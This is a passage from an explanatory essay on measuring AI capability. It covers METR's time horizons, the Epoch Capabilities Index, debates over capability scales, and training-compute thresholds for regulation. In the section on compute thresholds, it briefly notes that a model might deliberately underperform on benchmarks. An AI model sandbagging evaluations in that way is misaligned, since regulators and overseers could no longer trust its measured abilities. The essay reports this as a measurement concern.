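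Witkin also suspects that some models were trained on the answers. METR took the 97 software tasks from a collection, and acknowledges that about 34 per cent of that collection's tasks have public solutions. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from it, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. It is unclear how much memorised answers inflate the horizons, because a model may not have been trained on a public solution, or may not remember it if it was.

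Marcus makes a more basic objection that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty, because some things that people do quickly are hard for AI, and vice versa. Nguyen and Fithian's results count against this for METR's software tasks, where human time is a good predictor of difficulty for AI outside the 2-to-30-minute range. But when METR tried its method on tasks that involve understanding video, it found little correlation between human time and AI success, and questioned whether the time horizon was a sound measure for them. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon measured on software therefore can't be treated as a measure of AI capability in general.

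### METR's update of November 2026

METR extended its tests on 20 November 2026 in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and others are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

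METR chose some of the judgement tasks for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread through the economy gradually, like earlier technologies, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

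These tests partly answer the objection about realism, but they are hard to combine with the time horizon. If a model fails every attempt at a kind of task, METR can't find a length at which it succeeds half the time. When people score the work, the result also depends on who scores it and how strictly. And if METR only estimates how long the longest tasks take people, the time horizons of the strongest systems depend on those estimates rather than on measured times.

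The update has one appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people, another on diagnostics for the time horizon, and a third on the modelling method for what METR abbreviates as "MCI". These appendices suggest that METR no longer relies on the time horizon alone to describe capability.

### The 50 per cent bar

In May 2026, METR's chart showed a horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and some commentators worried that the model had "broken" the chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at a success rate of 50 per cent, which he considers a low bar, and that METR's tasks were still hard enough to measure the model at 80 or 95 per cent. He also pointed out that the chart covers only software, and that software engineers' real projects can last months or years.

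METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, which are much shorter than the 50 per cent ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50 per cent horizon was nearly five times as long for the later model, but the 80 per cent horizon was less than twice as long.

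Part of this apparently strong support for Marcus may come from the statistical method. METR's original method gives each system its own slope, and the slope for Opus 4.5 was unusually shallow, about 0.4 compared with 0.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later METR analysis gave every system the same slope and predicted new results better. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on nearly all their measures of accuracy. With a shared slope, the 80 per cent horizon is the same fraction of the 50 per cent horizon for every system, so the two always grow at the same rate. There may be too little data to show whether reliability is falling behind.

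The problem gets worse when the required success rate is higher. For Alder's model, with a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, the 95 per cent horizon is 4 minutes and the 99 per cent horizon is 36 seconds. Those values depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on the tasks being flawless. If the scoring program wrongly rejects good answers on one task in fifty, no system can reach 99 per cent. Marcus is right that many uses of AI require such reliability, but METR's tasks aren't suited to measuring it.

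On tasks at its 50 per cent horizon, a system also tends to solve some every time and others never, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 per cent of cases, a system's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60 per cent if METR's curve gave the chance of success on every individual task. This consistency is better for a user who can tell in advance which tasks the system will solve, but for one who can't, running the system again after a failure often won't help.

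### Comparison with research inside AI companies

Naam compares time horizons with the success of AI agents in the daily work of AI companies. He calculates that the agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Anthropic has published less detail, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

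According to Naam, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, using a rule of thumb that five points on the index double the 80 per cent horizon. METR didn't measure them. The longest 80 per cent horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is still 15 times OpenAI's figure, even though Mythos Preview is the older system.

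Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecasts suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length, in March and October. The last two rows of this table come from drawing METR's type of curve through each pair of rates, with each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
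| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

This calculation is crude, because two points are the minimum for fitting such a curve and the 80 per cent horizons lie far below the ranges that the data cover. The 50 per cent horizon doubles in about five months, which is close to METR's trend, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changes. Naam bases his claim of slow progress on the 80 per cent level, but someone who used the 50 per cent level could conclude from the same work that METR's trend was roughly right.

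METR's estimates may be higher than OpenAI's partly because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a task that takes them two hours might take METR's baseliners much longer. At the 50 per cent level, METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about five times OpenAI's implied figure for October, which is within the tenfold difference that METR considers possible between experts and its baseliners. At the 80 per cent level, the gap is at least fifteenfold. Faster experts can't explain all of that, so the messiness of real work probably explains some of the rest.

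## Combining many benchmarks into one score

METR can include a task in its time horizon only if it knows how long the task takes people, which is one reason why most of its tasks come from software. A composite index can also include tests of mathematics, science or vision that nobody has timed. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the result is harder to interpret. Most people have some idea what two hours of work means, but they would need the scale explained to understand a score of 150.

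### Weights that somebody chooses

The simplest index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, picks the benchmarks for its Intelligence Index and decides how much each one counts. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define by comparison with the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics and the storage of new memories, from a theory of human intelligence and gave each a weight of 10 per cent.

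With these weights, a model that scored 90 per cent on nine abilities and zero on storing memories would get 81 per cent overall. That seems too high for a model meant to replace an office worker, who has to remember previous days' work, but about right for one that answers unconnected questions. Measuring the model can't settle which weight is correct, but a reader who disagrees can see the weights and recalculate the total with different ones.

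Comparing models by their average score also requires a score for every model on every benchmark. If one model has been tested on ten benchmarks and another on only six, their averages aren't comparable. Evaluators who replace a benchmark that has become too easy therefore have to test the older models on the new one.

### Weights estimated from the scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can compare models that took different tests, because it estimates how hard each test is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. Both use the same formula:

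score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. This is item response theory again, but it treats each whole benchmark as a single test question.

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, then for a model with a capability of 140, α(C − D) is 0.2 × (−5) = −1, which gives a predicted score of 27 per cent. The predicted score rises to 50 per cent for a model at 145, 73 per cent at 150 and 95 per cent at 160.

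The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent. On WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual data and has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points.

Models that took different benchmarks can be compared through a model that took both. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.2. Alder's model took only the easy one and scored 73 per cent, so it is 5 points above that benchmark's difficulty. Birch's model took only the hard one and scored 27 per cent, so it is 5 points below that benchmark's difficulty. These results alone can't show which model is better. But Cedar's model took both and scored 88 per cent on the easy one and 12 per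 cent on the hard one, so it is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points harder than the easy one, and Birch's model is 10 points ahead of Alder's.

The comparison depends on accurate scores from the model that links the two benchmarks. If Cedar had trained its model on leaked questions from the hard test and scored 50 per cent, the two benchmarks would appear to be only 10 points apart. Birch's model would then appear to drop level with Alder's, although neither company had done anything differently. One inaccurate score distorts the comparison less when many models link each pair of benchmarks.

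Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance, so software has to estimate them together with the capabilities. Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then had the software adjust them all until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

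Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent. Scores near the extremes are weak evidence of how capable a model is. With a slope of 0.2, one more ECI point adds about 5 percentage points to a score of 50 per cent, but only about 1 to a score of 95 per cent.

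A benchmark has more influence on a model's ECI if its slope is steep, its results are consistent and the model's score isn't close to 0 or 100 per cent. Nobody at Epoch AI sets these weights by hand, but people do choose which benchmarks to include, which affects the weights indirectly. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though no model's answers would change. They also think their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

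### Where 130 and 150 come from

The scores determine only the product α(C − D), so many sets of values for α, C and D fit equally well. Dividing C and D by 10 in the example above and multiplying α by 10 puts the models at 14 and 15, the benchmark at 14.5 and the slope at 2, but the predicted scores are still 27 and 73 per cent. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty also leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the two.

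Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit for the scale. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI rescales its raw values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Rescaling the three older scores in the same way makes each raw unit worth about 24 points and puts GPT-4 at 125.

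Converting the scores changes the ratios between them but not the ratios between their differences. GPT-5's score is 66 per cent higher than GPT-4's on the raw scale but only 20 per cent higher on the converted one, so neither percentage is meaningful. On both scales, however, GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is four times as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4. Stevens calls scales that behave this way interval scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit are examples.

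Other indices use different conventions. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research, sets the model Kimi K2.7 at 0 and makes each unit a tenth of a step in the logistic formula. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates capability to track the quality-adjusted price of AI services, fixes certain benchmarks instead of models. This prevents recent benchmarks with few results from distorting the comparison between older and newer models.

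Epoch AI defines the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as exactly 130 and 150, so these two scores have no published uncertainty. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Scores can also change when Epoch AI adds new results for other models, because it estimates all the scores together.

### Whether ten points always mean the same amount

According to Epoch AI, the ECI scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. The formula makes equal rises equivalent in one precise sense, because on any given benchmark they multiply the ratio of marks gained to marks lost by the same factor. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a ten-point rise multiplies that ratio by 7.4, which is enough to move a score from 27 to 73 per cent, or from 73 to 95 per cent.

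But the same scores also fit a scale on which the steps are unequal. Define a model's strength, Q, so that it is 1 at an ECI of 130 and doubles every ten points, and convert each benchmark's difficulty into B in the same way. The matching formula is

score = Qᵃ / (Qᵃ + Bᵃ)

where a is about 14.4 times the old slope. For the benchmark in the example, B is 2.83 and a is about 2.9.

| ECI | Strength Q | Predicted score, either formula |
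|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 | 5% |
| 140 | 2 | 27% |
| 150 | 4 | 73% |
| 160 | 8 | 95% |

The two formulas predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so benchmark results can't be used to choose between them. But they give different sizes for the same improvement. The last two steps in the table, from 140 to 150 and from 150 to 160, are equal in ECI, but in strength the second is twice the first. Changing the unit didn't affect the ratio of one lead to another, but switching from ECI to strength does. GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet goes from four times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4 to about ten times. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes the choice of a scale for a hidden factor as arbitrary.

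METR's time horizon is in effect a scale of the second kind. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the horizon has the same role as C, but METR reports the horizon itself, in minutes. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon for 60 per cent of METR's models, then tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent. By their formula, the horizon doubles roughly every 4.5 points on the ECI scale, close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of five.

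A steady rise in ECI and an explosive rise in hours of work can therefore describe the same progress. Asking which curve shows the true shape of progress assumes that capability itself has a separate scale to compare them with.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that there is "no good y-axis" for capability, meaning no scale on which one more unit always represents the same improvement. It compares the ECI with IQ. The people who construct IQ scores choose how to spread them out, so the scores don't show that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130. In the ECI, the spacing depends on the assumption that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the data would determine only the order of the models.

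Lewis also considers the more favourable case where all the benchmarks have the same slope. Ten points would then mean the same improvement in the odds of success on every question, and Luce and Tukey's result on additive scales could justify treating the steps as equal. But the scale would measure only success at answering benchmark questions. Measuring general mathematical ability would still require knowing how it relates to that success, and the relation could be any increasing function. Similarly, running speed can be measured on a valid scale, but a footballer who runs twice as fast isn't twice as good at football.

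He argues against using hours as the scale by pointing to the jump in time horizon from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. If every extra minute were an equal advance, that upgrade would exceed all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. The argument relies on intuition, but it is persuasive and gives some reason to prefer a logarithmic scale such as the ECI. It doesn't show that each ECI point is an equal advance, because many other scales would also make the upgrade look smaller.

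Epoch AI's claim is right if it means that equal steps in ECI have equal effects in its formula. Benchmark scores can't support it as a claim about how impressive the improvements are. Epoch AI partly concedes this by warning that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI.

Many uses of the index require only that it rank models correctly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used it to check whether academic studies test up-to-date models, and found that the models in the median study were 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. The ranking alone is enough to conclude that these studies use weaker models than they could have used. The paper also describes the gap as about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a comparison that requires a point to represent the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale. *ai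 benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests avoiding such comparisons by tracking specific milestones or putting sample outputs side by side.

### Whether one number is enough

Even ranking the models assumes that a single number can describe each one. Ho and colleagues write that this "is of course not the case" but assume it for simplicity. They check how well the assumption works by predicting each benchmark score from the fitted values. The predictions account for 81 per cent of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent for those with more than 25.

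The prediction errors have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A single ability plus random noise wouldn't explain why one company's models consistently do better than predicted in one subject and worse in another.

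Greg Burnham at Epoch AI looked for such patterns in almost the same data with *principal component analysis*. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that varies most in what remains, and so on. According to Ho and colleagues, he found that two components explained most of the variation. The first was roughly the general capability that the ECI measures. He called the second "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are, like many Claude models, strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

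Two models with the same ECI can therefore suit very different jobs. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which help show these differences. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well in other areas.

Adding people to the comparison makes the problem worse. Most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single difficulty scale can fit both patterns. In 2026, researchers built a Bayesian version of the index that estimates four abilities for each test-taker and includes nine human groups, ranging from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark weights the four abilities differently, and strength in one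 can make up for weakness in another.

The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

| Ability | Where the best models stood in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | About level with skilled generalists |
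| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on the newest models |

The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-ability version. But the table of scores was only 6 per cent full, with about six scores per test-taker, and without further assumptions, different runs of the software produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to require that experts be at least as good as generalists at everything, and to assume that each new release in a model family would probably improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, mainly on agentic capabilities. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that more than one ability is needed than that these four are the right ones.

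Averaging each benchmark into one score may also hide differences between models. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found roughly five times as many dimensions in results for individual questions as in benchmark averages, and another that found that models with identical average scores can disagree on 16 to 66 per cent of the questions. Epoch AI uses averages because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

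### Is general capability just model size?

A single factor can dominate benchmark scores without being an ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) suspected that earlier researchers who found a general ability in language models had mostly measured the number of parameters. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so a factor extracted from what the scores have in common will tend to reflect size. Human intelligence tests don't have a comparable problem, because the number of neurons doesn't vary a thousandfold between people.

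Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled items. Scores on different tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on every task. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains only part of the agreement between tasks.

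The main analysis uses *factor models*, which treat each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to the task. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" makes two changes to the usual version. It lets model size influence the hidden abilities, and it replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve like Epoch AI's. The shares in this table are of the variation that the factors jointly explain:

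| Relation between ability and score | Model size included? | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped curve | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-shaped curve | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that including model size shows the dominant factor to be an illusion. But the factor had already split up in the second row, before size entered the analysis, and adding size changed almost nothing. The S-shaped curve seems to have caused the split. The three remaining factors also all increase with model size, so they probably correlate with one another, and correlated abilities can still share a general ability.

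Including size improved two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters, but the model without size did better on measures of fit alone. Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, training the software on the lowest 80 per cent of scores on that task and using it to predict the highest 20 per cent. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. It beat the rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 per cent of it came from a single task.

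The thesis gives good reason to worry that a general factor partly reflects size, and shows that the number and strength of the factors can depend on a technical choice about the curve. It doesn't establish that general capability disappears once size is taken into account. All 19 of its tasks were multiple-choice and came from one collection, so they can't show how agents' abilities on long tasks are related.

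### A summary or a common cause

Two indices with similar formulas can mean very different things. A cost-of-living index summarises the prices of rent, food and transport, without implying that a hidden "cost of living" makes rent go up. Adding childcare to the basket changes what the index means. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever, a cough and a blood test result is claiming that the infection caused all three. Another blood test would give her more evidence about the infection without changing what she means by it.

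The score of Hendrycks and colleagues summarizes ten abilities, weighted to reflect a view of what general intelligence should include. It can therefore be useful even if those abilities aren't correlated in AI models. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac, who studied 591 models, couldn't get an acceptable fit when they sorted benchmark tasks into categories from the same theory of human abilities. That result would be a serious problem for anyone who claimed that these human abilities cause the models' scores, but the score can be useful as a summary without that claim being true.

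Item response theory predicts every score from one hidden quantity, so it has the form of a claim that the scores share a common cause. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) likewise defines a capability as a hidden property that "explains and predicts success across tasks". Epoch AI also says the ECI captures a broad underlying capability, similar to what an IQ test aims to measure.

The two readings lead to different conclusions when a company trains for a test. Suppose an index is the plain average of ten benchmarks, and Alder raises its score on one from 50 to 90 per cent by practising similar questions, while its other scores stay the same. The index rises by 4 points. If the index is only a summary, the rise is genuine, because that benchmark is part of what the index means. If it is meant to measure an underlying ability, the nine unchanged scores suggest that the ability hasn't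 improved and that the tenth score has become a worse indicator of it. Epoch AI takes the second view when it warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and so get an ECI that overstates their models' capabilities. It thinks developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may do this more aggressively.

Correlations between benchmarks can't establish that they measure a single underlying ability. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Benchmark scores rise together in a similar way across AI models from several years, because newer models generally have more training compute, better data and better methods, and their developers try to improve many skills at once. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared the Artificial Analysis index with six other measures across 20 models, one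 of which was the model's release date, and found rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.97. Krsteski and colleagues built capability scores from public results for AI agents and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI. Such agreement gives some confidence in the order of models, but progress on many separate skills at once would also produce it.

A better test of whether the scores have a common cause would be to change something in a model and see which scores change. Kearns, who used only existing results, disclaims any causal conclusion and suggests experiments that alter the parts of a network linked to a particular ability. If one general ability lay behind the scores, weakening it should lower them all, with the largest drops on the benchmarks where scores rise most steeply with ability at that model's level. Until an experiment shows this pattern, it is safer to treat the ECI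 as a summary of the scores. It is a rather good summary, since it predicts most benchmark scores fairly well from a single number.

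## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Nobody can calculate a model's ECI until the model exists and people have tested it. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, which is one reason why lawmakers use it to pick out models that may be dangerous. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors when they predict text.
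2. Models that make smaller errors are more capable.
3. More capable models pose more risk.
4. Developers can know a model's training compute before they release it.

### Compute and prediction error

The evidence for the link between compute and prediction error is strong. Researchers measure the error by the *loss*, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it follows a formula:

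L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the other constants to data. In an invented example, E is 1.7, both exponents are 0.3, and the last two terms are 0.2 each, so the loss is 2.1. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten halves those two terms and lowers the loss to 1.9. By the 6ND rule, this takes 100 times as much compute. Another hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss only to 1.8. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 12 per cent to 15 and then 17.

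*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collects results for 231 models spanning more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, and larger training runs clearly tended to have lower loss. But the constants in the formula depend on the training method and the data, so two developers who use the same compute in different ways can get different losses.

### Prediction error and capability

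Few people use a model just to predict the next token, so a regulator also needs to know how loss relates to performance on useful or dangerous tasks. Forecasters often predict the loss from compute, then use an S-shaped curve to convert it into a benchmark score. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite cases where this method fails. Scores on some tasks stop rising while the loss continues to fall, and on a few benchmarks larger models do worse than smaller ones. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute correlates weakly with average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a problem for a regulator mainly worried about one ability, such as help with making a virus.

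Training methods introduced since 2024 have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still much more capable, scoring about 13 ECI points higher in the results of Ho, Denain and colleagues.

Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for *post-training*, all the training that comes afterwards. New reinforcement-learning methods for reasoning then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI says the factor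 of ten is rough and varies between benchmarks. It thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have taken too much time and too many experiments.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only their final training runs. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, so the reversal could be temporary. But other models also suggest that training compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold each year. Some of the largest models, such as Llama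 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform smaller rivals.

Training compute can still distinguish the capability of a frontier model from that of a model trained with a thousandth as much, but it is a poor guide to how models near the frontier rank. GPT-4.5 was trained with more compute than GPT-5 but is less capable, so a threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5.

### Compute used after training

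A model can perform better after training if it uses more compute to answer, even though its training compute stays the same. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 500,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the answer may be much better. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness more than tripled between low and max effort, without more training.

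Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish two ways to use the extra compute. A model can reason for longer in a single attempt, or make many attempts and select one. Accuracy often rises in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, so each tenfold increase adds a similar number of percentage points until accuracy stops improving. The idea is older than language models, since AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, was far stronger when it searched through possible moves than when it used only its trained network.

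Erben and colleagues leave inference out of the threshold unless it takes place during training, because they expect people who build on a model to adopt inference techniques later. This reasoning is less convincing when the developer itself sells several levels of reasoning effort. However, including inference would be difficult, since nobody knows before release how much of it customers will use. Adding up all their use wouldn't help either, because answering a billion easy questions doesn't make a model more capable. The relevant quantity is the compute available for each task, and only testing can show what a model can do with a given amount.

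### Capability and risk

The same capability can be more dangerous at one time than at another. A model that finds software flaws is a serious threat when only attackers have it, and a smaller one after defenders have used similar models to fix the flaws. Erben and colleagues cite such adaptation as a reason to raise thresholds over time, and describe the relation between capability and systemic risk as "poorly understood". Risk also depends on who uses a model and how many people do. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models that had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks gave beginners in a laboratory no clear advantage.

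*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to halt very large training runs. As an argument for compute thresholds, it points out that tests for dangerous capabilities can't find dangers that nobody has thought of, while limiting compute restricts every frontier model because they all need a great deal of it. This is a fair criticism of relying on tests alone. But compute can warn of unknown dangers only if those dangers tend to grow with compute, which the argument assumes.

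### What developers know before release

The claim that compute is known early is the best supported. Erben and colleagues describe how a developer's estimate improves as training approaches. Three to twelve months before training, the developer has a rough model size and knows how many chips it could use. Small-scale experiments, usually two to six weeks before training, make the estimate more reliable. By the last two weeks, the developer has settled the design and committed the chips. Training then typically takes two to six months, so a regulator who learns of the training run at the start has months to prepare.

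This timetable assumes one large training run with a clear start. A company that continuously updates the same model has no such starting point, and a company that adds a lot of reinforcement learning to an existing model may need much less planning.

The alternatives to training compute also have problems. A law that used training cost would have to specify whether salaries and failed experiments count, and computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year. Erben and colleagues estimate that a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $7 million. After five years, the same amount would pay for 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Benchmark scores are closer to what regulators care about, but they are available only after training, depend on elicitation, and can be too low if a model or its developer deliberately underperforms. Erben and colleagues think that a varied set of benchmarks would reduce some of these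 problems.

They also suggest using benchmarks to check the compute that developers report. If a model performs unusually well for its declared compute, the regulator would investigate. This could expose a company that had hidden part of its training, but it would also flag one that had found a better method.

### Using compute to choose which models to examine

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and capability is becoming too unpredictable to base thresholds on, since smaller models often beat larger ones. Erben and colleagues accept much of this but argue that a threshold only has to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. Similarly, a health service might invite everyone over 50 for cancer screening because age is easy to check and related to the risk, then use a scan to look for the cancer itself.

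On this view, if the threshold includes a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and the regulator has to evaluate the model. Missing a dangerous model is worse, but the European Commission can designate models below its threshold. This seems to me the right way to use compute, but it depends on the Commission having other sources of information, such as public benchmark results, that give it a reason to look at a model nobody has notified it about.

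The number of models above a fixed threshold also won't stay at 10 or 20. Erben and colleagues think a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP already covers too many older models and recommend 10²⁶. They also propose setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and it would rise as the largest runs grew.

A rising compute threshold suits a regulator who wants to see new capabilities when they first appear. Covering every model with a particular dangerous ability requires a falling threshold, because better methods let developers reach that ability with less compute each year.

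### Effective compute

*Effective compute* is an attempt to adjust for better methods:

effective compute = physical compute × (compute once needed ÷ compute now needed for equal performance)

If developers needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level of performance on the reference date and now need 3 × 10²⁴, the ratio is 3. A new run of 10²⁵ FLOP then counts as 3 × 10²⁵, because matching it with the old methods would have taken that much compute.

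The result depends on how fast efficiency grows. Published estimates include 3, 6 and 60 times a year:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | A 10²⁵ FLOP run after one year counts as | After two years | FLOP needed after one year to match an old 10²⁵ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10²³ |

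The highest figure is 20 times the lowest after one year and 400 times after two. The last column shows how a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would change if lawmakers defined it in effective compute. At the fastest rate, it would fall within a year almost to the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses to help identify general-purpose models.

### Where the three estimates come from

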